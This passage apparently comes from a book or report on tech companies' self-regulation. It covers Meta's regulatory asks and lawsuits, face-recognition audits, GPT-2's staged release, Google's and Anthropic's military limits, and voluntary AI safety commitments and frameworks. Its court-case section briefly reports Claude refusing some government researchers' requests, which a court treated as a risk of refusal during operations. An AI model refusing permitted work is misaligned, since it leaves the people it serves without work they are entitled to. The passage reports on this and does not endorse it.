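A year after the scandal broke, Zuckerberg (2019), in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, asked governments for new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability (a user's right to move data from one service to another). He suggested that outside bodies set content standards and measure companies against them, and that every major service publish a quarterly report on its removals. He also wanted common standards for verifying political advertisers, and on privacy he endorsed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including sanctions for companies that make mistakes. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, called this a huge shift.

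Facebook already published removal reports and verified political advertisers in many countries, so these rules would have cost its rivals more than they cost Facebook. That doesn't make the rules bad, since in the two-company example a law that makes both companies careful benefits the public as well as the company that was already careful. But a small competitor may be unable to afford review systems like Facebook's, and the law could then protect Facebook from competition.

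Zuckerberg also wanted a common privacy framework to replace rules that vary by country and state. In the United States, this would require federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. He did not ask for rules on how a service ranks posts or holds its users' attention. Gross (2019) reported in *The Week in Internet News* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to his content proposal because it saw "fundamental problems" with governments policing harmful content.

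### The Haugen documents and the research on teenagers

In September 2021 the American press began publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied and also given to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The most damaging concerned Instagram, which Facebook owned. Facebook's researchers had run focus groups, online surveys and diary studies in 2019 and 2020, according to Her Circle's *Instagram Makes Body Image Issues Worse For One In Three Teen Girls*. On one slide they wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

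The evidence behind that sentence was weaker than its wording suggests. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the figure rested on 150 respondents out of a few thousand, so "one in three" was roughly 50 girls. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. The researchers had asked girls how they thought Instagram affected them, which cannot establish how they would have felt without it. Facebook said in notes released with the slides that the method was unfit to evaluate causal claims.

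Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, gave the company's main reply, correctly pointing out that the question concerned girls who already had body-image issues. Among them, 22 per cent said Instagram made things better and 45.5 per cent reported no effect. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. This comparison is less convincing as a defence, because relief for some girls does not cancel the distress of others, and a safety team would want to know about that distress whatever the balance.

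Outside researchers disagreed about whether social media harms young people. The psychologist Candice Odgers told Michigan Public that large peer-reviewed studies had found few links between media use and young people's well-being. Brown (2021) argued in *Facebook has known for a year and a half* that researchers had already documented the harm without the help of a leak.

The documents are therefore weak evidence that Instagram harms teenagers, but fairly strong evidence that the company was not fully candid. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Both statements may be true on average, but neither man mentioned the internal findings. The Wall Street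 Journal (2021) also reported that Facebook had not shared its research with academics or lawmakers who asked for it.

A later allegation is more serious because it concerns an experiment, which can test causes, unlike a survey of perceptions. School districts suing Meta claimed in a court filing unsealed in November 2025 that in 2020 the company had studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week, found that they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and then dropped the project. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. People who know they have quit may report what they expect to feel.

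### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from many of the lawsuits that companies usually face when their products may be hurting people. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the post and left it up. A second clause protects sites that remove material in good faith. Section 230 does not cover federal crimes, copyright or, since 2018, some claims over sex trafficking.

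Congress meant Section 230 to encourage self-restraint. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards, so a site that made no effort to moderate would have been safer from lawsuits. Section 230 ended that incentive, but it also took away most of the legal pressure on sites to prevent harm. People harmed by what a site carried could still complain or leave, but they could rarely sue it, and courts often applied the protection to recommending posts as well as hosting them.

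Defenders of Section 230 answer that without it, sites would delete anything anyone complained about, and only the largest companies could pay for the lawyers. At the March 2021 hearing, Zuckerberg proposed a compromise in which large platforms would keep its protection only if they had adequate systems, as Facebook already did, for finding and removing unlawful content.

Section 230 has never protected a company's own statements, including its reassurances to the public. Lawyers for young users and for the states therefore accused Meta of deceiving people and designing harmful features, instead of blaming it for particular posts. In August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to stop the states' trial, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

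### The Oversight Board

Zuckerberg's 2019 article also announced an independent body that users could appeal to. The Oversight Board, whose members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, began taking cases in October 2020. Meta pays for it through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's budget.

The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must obey unless doing so would break the law. The board can only recommend changes to policies, algorithms or products, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days. In its annual reports the board has counted between two thirds and three quarters of its recommendations as fully carried out, partly carried out or in progress. That is a respectable record for an adviser, but including partial and unfinished changes is generous, and much of the evidence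 comes from Meta.

The board's larger weakness is that it depends on Meta for information. Haugen's documents described a programme called cross-check, which treated millions of prominent users more leniently than everyone else. In October 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming when asked about it. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. INPO's inspectors see a whole plant, whereas the Oversight Board mostly sees disputed posts. Nobody can appeal to it about a recommendation system or an unpublished study of teenagers.

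### Age checks at the app store

From about 2021 Facebook ran advertisements calling for updated internet regulation and pointing out that America's last comprehensive rules dated from 1996. Meta has since lobbied over AI rules too, but its most successful campaign is to have Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, verify each user's age and get a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app.

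There is a reasonable case for this, since a single check would spare families from proving a child's age to each of the many apps teenagers use. But Biometric Update's *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* reports that advocates think Meta backs the idea partly because it moves liability from platforms to app stores. Google's privacy policy director objected in 2025 that it would expose detailed age data to millions of developers and leave out desktop computers and pre-installed apps, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Apple and Google offered state lawmakers a rival bill that only attorneys general could enforce, which would rule out private lawsuits.

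Tech Times' *Apple App Store Use in Texas Begins Mandatory Age Verification* (2026) reports that Texas was the first state to put an app store accountability law into force, and that Apple began checking ages there in June 2026 after lobbying against the law. In July the Supreme Court declined to block it while a legal challenge continues. Utah, Louisiana, Alabama and California follow in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The Reach Of State App Store Accountability Laws Expands In 2027* (2026). California's version puts the duty on operating systems and does not require parental consent.

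Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia's social media age verification law can be enforced, federal judges say* reports that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, sued Georgia over a law that makes social media companies check users' ages themselves. NetChoice argued that age checks force people of every age to identify themselves before they can read lawful speech. A trade group does not speak for each member on every point, but this objection applies at least as strongly to age checks at the app store, which almost every phone user would have to pass.

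The app-store laws may help Meta less than its critics assume. The laws require app makers to receive each user's age band and act on it. According to The Legal 500, app makers will then know when a user is a minor, which can trigger other privacy laws. A platform could no longer easily claim that it did not know some of its users were children.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Each year they must assess the serious risks that their services create, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. As in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, companies assess themselves first, but under the Act a public authority can reject their assessment.

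In December 2026 the European Commission said in preliminary findings that Meta had named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and that the risk had stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejected the findings and said that it took down more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. That number does not show that the risk fell, since removals can rise while the remaining ads still reach millions of people. The case shows why written assessments are useful, because the regulator could compare four of Meta's own reports to check what had changed.

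Enforcement of the DSA has been slow. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against Meta that covered, among other things, how users report illegal content. It made Meta's commitments binding in November 2026. Meta had four months to cut the route to its reporting tool from between 11 and 20 clicks to two, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports. Preliminary findings on under-13s and on addictive design, from April and July 2026, had not led to a fine by that November.

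### The youth-harm lawsuits

American courts acted later but demanded more. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, and Meta has appealed. The same month a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about young people's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for teenagers' mental health. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with a second teenager at the end of October, shortly before her trial in Los Angeles, leaving Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only remaining defendant in her case, and that thousands of similar suits were pending.

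The largest case, in which a coalition of states sued Meta in 2023 for allegedly designing addictive features and hiding the risks, ended in August. Eight days into the trial, Meta settled without admitting liability. PPC Land, citing the court papers, puts the settlement at between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. Even the upper figure averages less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. The product changes probably matter more. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and they no longer see how many likes a post has. An independent auditor reports to the states, although its recommendations are not binding, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. Meta must also stop making misleading statements about its safety features, so its future promises about them carry legal weight.

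The deal resembles a Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent, audited limits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block lengthens. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and it has urged TikTok and YouTube to join. The rivals have little reason to volunteer because, as the privacy group EPIC points out, Meta owes the settlement's final $5 billion or so only if they make matching payments.

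The contrast with Europe is awkward for supporters of detailed rules. The EU had the more elaborate law, yet the day after the American settlement a Commission spokesman asked Meta to give European children similar protection, according to The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026). The lawsuits also forced the disclosure of internal documents and put executives on the witness stand. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and the lawsuits came more than a decade after large numbers of teenagers had begun using these services.

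### What asking for regulation changed

Meta's largest changes for young users followed public exposure or legal danger. It paused plans for a children's version of Instagram two weeks after the first Haugen articles. It introduced restricted Teen Accounts in 2024, the year after the states sued, and accepted hard time limits once the trial had begun. It is hard to find a comparable change that resulted from Zuckerberg's request for rules in 2019. The timing does not prove that pressure caused each step, and Meta says it has been building safety tools for more than a decade.

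The company has also resisted rules of the kind he requested. He had wanted common standards for political advertising, but when the EU adopted detailed ones, Meta called them unworkable and in October 2025 stopped carrying political advertisements there. He had also praised the GDPR and its sanctions, yet Meta appealed when the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion under that law in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. A company can favour a kind of law and still think a particular one badly written or wrongly applied, so neither reaction is necessarily hypocritical. But a general request for regulation gives lawmakers little indication of which rules the company will accept.

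Meta's requests for regulation affected the law more than the company's own conduct. Its app-store campaign helped put legal duties on Apple and Google in several states. When it settled with the attorneys general, Meta (2026) announced new limits and promised in the same announcement to keep advocating for laws that make app stores verify age.

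## Products held back: face recognition, military work and GPT-2, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 and 2019, while Facebook was asking governments for rules, Google let a military contract lapse, Microsoft refused to sell face recognition to some buyers, and OpenAI held back its best language model. Such refusals are stronger evidence of self-restraint than requests for regulation, because the company gives something up. But some of these companies gave up very little, and several later narrowed or dropped their restrictions.

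### Face recognition

Face recognition software identifies a person by comparing their face with stored photographs. Related software guesses traits such as gender. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) tested the software that guesses gender, and it made bias in these products a public issue. Existing test collections consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and sorted them by skin type, on a scale that dermatologists use. They then ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The table gives each product's error rate.

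| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3 per cent, so a buyer who saw only that figure would not have known that the product failed on one in five darker-skinned women.

The audit measured only how well software guessed gender from official portraits, whereas police want to identify suspects, often from much worse pictures. In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* found that Amazon's product, Rekognition, misclassified the gender of 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that guessing gender is different from identifying people. But that December the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, published tests of software that checks whether two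 photographs show the same person, where a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

Publicity led the companies to fix part of the problem without any law requiring it. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the three original products, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Megvii and 17 per cent at IBM. Whether police should scan crowds at all remained unsettled, and if anything the improvement made that question more pressing, since software that recognises everyone equally well is a better surveillance tool.

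Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law on face recognition in July 2018 and set out its contents that December in *Facial Recognition: It's Time for Action*. Companies would have to let outsiders test their software, people would have to review important decisions, and police would generally need a court order to track a particular person. Smith warned of a "race to the bottom", in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which companies had to choose between social responsibility and market success.

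Microsoft was already refusing some sales of face recognition software. Smith said in April 2019 that it had turned down a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped, because the software would misidentify women and minorities more often. It had also declined to put the software on cameras across the capital of a country he did not name. It did sell the software to an American prison, where it thought the use was limited enough.

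Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law close to Smith's design in March 2020. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. The law requires public agencies to test the software, train their staff, publish a report on how they will use it, and have a person review decisions with legal effects. Police need a warrant for continuous surveillance except in emergencies, and vendors must open their products to independent testing.

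The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted a moratorium and opposed the law. Critics argued that a set of procedures makes the technology respectable and relieves pressure on legislators who might otherwise have banned it. Microsoft's bill can be read, like the factory's voluntary pollution cuts, as an offer just large enough to head off something stricter, but nobody can show that a moratorium would have passed without it. The law also left room for stricter local rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using face recognition.

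In his defence, Smith argued that when one responsible company refuses a sale, a less scrupulous one makes it, so a rule for every company does more good than a few companies abstaining. In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. The next day, Microsoft said that it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a national law governing it, and Smith repeated his worry about which companies would remain in the market.

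He had some reason to worry. Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites, was by its own count already supplying hundreds of police agencies, and it continued to do so. But the three larger companies were probably giving up little revenue. Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid it a few dollars a month, according to records that the ACLU obtained.

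Congress had still passed no law on face recognition by May 2021, when Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely. IBM had ruled out only "general purpose" software, and in 2023 it took a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise. In 2022 Microsoft retired gender guessing, the feature that *Gender Shades* had tested, and began vetting customers for much of its remaining face recognition service. Google had said in December 2018 that it would not sell a general face recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. This meant giving up potential sales but no existing ones, and Google continued to match faces in Google Photos.

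### GPT-2

Holding a product back has less effect once other people can build it. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code to gain time for discussion. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It admitted that it was unsure of the decision and that other laboratories could reproduce the work.

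OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse during those months. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the August version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

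Some researchers, among them Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear for publicity and making its results impossible to check. Journalists had seen GPT-2 before most researchers did, and headlines about an AI too dangerous to release brought OpenAI far more attention than a text generator would normally get. But OpenAI also spent nine months studying misuse, which a company that wanted only attention had no need to do. The main report on the experiment, though, came largely from OpenAI's own staff.

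The absence of misuse could mean that the delay prevented it or that the danger was small. The second explanation looks likelier, at least for the later months. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, at an estimated cost of $50,000, and no wave of abuse followed. OpenAI lost no sales, since GPT-2 was not for sale, and its caution was a greater burden on outside researchers than on the company.

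### Google and Project Maven

Google's best-known refusal followed protests by its staff. In 2017 the company became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and track objects in drone footage. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, includes a timeline of the episode. The contract was worth less than $10 million, but people inside Google saw it as a way into larger defence work. Between 3,100 and 4,600 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and at least a dozen resigned. In 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

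In 2018 Google published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the principles.

Google probably gave up less than it seems. It also said at the time that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, and the Pentagon cancelled the project in 2021, after Microsoft had won it. Google's principles had never ruled out military work in general, and in December 2022 it won a place, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, on the $9 billion replacement contract.

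Google removed the list in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. About 600 employees wrote to the chief executive in April 2026 to oppose closer work with the Pentagon, far fewer than in 2018. Days later, news reports confirmed a deal to use Gemini, Google's main AI model, on classified military networks.

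The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic announced that it would supply its Claude models to intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data analysis company. These are dated changes to published policies or announced deals, so the finding does not depend on the grades that the institute's reviewers gave.

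There is a serious argument for the reversals. If AI gives armies an advantage, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help may lose that advantage to a dictatorship whose engineers have no choice. Project Maven also continued after Google left, and Palantir became its main software supplier. But the argument is weakened because it was just as available in 2018, when Google made the promise. A pledge gives people little protection if the company will drop it when rivals or enemies press ahead, because that is when they need it most.

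### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for the military to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits through its software and could not see how the department used Claude.

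In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, agencies can buy personal data, and an AI system could combine it into a file on every citizen, whereas a human analyst can read only a limited amount.

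The department's best argument is that a vendor should not decide how the military lawfully uses AI. Thayer (2026) objected to a vendor of critical AI having such control in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that, and voters cannot remove a software executive as they can a president. Anthropic replied that the department did not have to buy from it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move its work to another supplier.

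Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

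On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The next day OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the department's classified networks.

The refusal moved the sale to a rival almost at once, as Smith had predicted for face recognition. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI, after critics complained of loopholes, added contract terms against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data. But the American government punished the company that held back, and went well beyond taking its business elsewhere, whereas in the two-company example the fine was for the company that rushed.

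### The strike on Minab

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic for its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but criticised its "questionable military engagements". They cited press reports that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, may have helped to select a girls' school in Minab, Iran, as a target on 28 February. The strike killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

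The link remains unconfirmed. When the report appeared in July, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied it, and the military was still investigating. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. If the reports are right, the limits by Amodei's account cover little, since they allow software to propose targets faster than people can check them as long as someone approves each one. A company that cannot see how its customer uses a system also would not find out about a violation.

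### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so, or that it could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, writing "we are very close here".

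The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. The department remained free to choose another supplier, but Judge Lin objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from everyone else.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and thought it was, because Claude had refused some researchers' requests at one agency and might refuse again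 during an operation. The majority held that the law did not require bad intent. It also found that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the designation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this law requires malicious intent too.

The difference in wording gives the majority a real legal argument, but its evidence looks weaker. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers ask whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds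 Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that writes limits into a military contract would then risk losing both that contract and its role in other firms' defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because the same court had overturned panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the California ruling blocks the wider ban, and the department can still exclude Claude from its own contracts and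 its contractors' work on them.

Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has assessed that estimate. Even if the true figure is far lower, Anthropic's two limits probably cost more than any other refusal described here. Almost nine months after Hegseth's deadline, the company was still defending them.

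## Voluntary AI promises and how far they were kept, 2023 to mid-2026

Anthropic's two military limits were terms for a single customer. AI companies made their broader safety promises to governments and the public, usually with no contract behind them. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the first set at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

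1. test models for dangerous abilities, using outsiders as well as staff ("red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for example by paying them;
5. help people recognise sound and images made by AI, for example through watermarks;
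6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are suitable;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with major problems, such as cancer and climate change.

The companies agreed to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without testing it and still keep its promise. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, but neither version assigned anyone to check compliance.

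### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions that used the promises' own wording. The promise about risks to society, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. A company earned a point on a question if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Leaks and press reports did not count.

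Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people giving out points at random, at the rate these companies earned them, would have agreed about half the time, so the scores are better than guesswork, but many are still open to dispute. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to advance privacy.

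The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association founded by leading AI companies. The other ten signatories averaged 41 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

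Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores average 17.) This promise is important because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without the company's controls. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three questions, and no company satisfied all three.

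A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its model weights, though it may still have done so. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and detailed descriptions of their security could help attackers. Some signatories build few models of their own, so they have little to steal. But three companies disclosed a fair amount about their security, which suggests that the others could have said more without much danger.

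The method could also inflate companies' scores. Those with no audio or image models automatically earned full marks for watermarking, one reason 14 of the 16 scored 100 per cent on that promise. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway as advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. They had signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

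The 53 per cent therefore reflects how much the public could confirm more than how much the companies did. It also cannot show what the promises changed, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored well partly because their business already suited the commitments. They recommend that future signatories report publicly after six months on what they did about each promise.

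Public evidence has grown since the end of 2024, mainly because several signatories have published detailed safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's policy devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards the company uses. But the improvement is uneven. The paper gave Amazon 74 per cent for security and Meta 10 per cent.

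### The Seoul promise

Companies published these policies because of a second set of commitments, which 16 of them made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a few others joined later. Each signatory agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework stating which AI capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the threshold it had set.

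This went much further than the White House promises, none of which required a company to stop. Its weakness was that each company chose its own threshold.

Twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues made their count. Six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Signatories had promised to publish, so not doing so was a failure to keep the commitment. In July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish full frameworks.

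In a parallel scheme in China, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). An update in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

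### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background.

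The company then tests how close each model is. In one common design, people without specialist training try to plan an attack, some with the model's help and others with only the internet, and experts compare the plans. Testers have to work hard to get the model's best performance, because a test that falls short of that can make a dangerous model look safe.

If the model has reached the threshold, or if the company can't rule it out, the company must add safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic screens questions and answers with separate programs, exempts customers it trusts, pays people who find ways around the screening, and tightens security for the weights. It turned on these protections for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

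Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Without such a pledge, a company could learn from the earlier steps that a model was dangerous but have no obligation to hold it back.

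A company can loosen any of these steps. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several small lapses, which it lists in the policy's change log (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, had left some basic prompting techniques out of others, and in one area had not designed its tests to give the promised early warning. It judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe, which is plausible for the models of 2024. Few companies publish their own failures, but Anthropic also extended the interval it had missed, from three months between tests to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing.

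In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to trigger, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from this kind of model came mostly from large numbers of users getting past its screening and hardly at all from theft. That may be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic made a sensible correction or weakened the standard to suit the product.

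### Twelve frameworks against older industries

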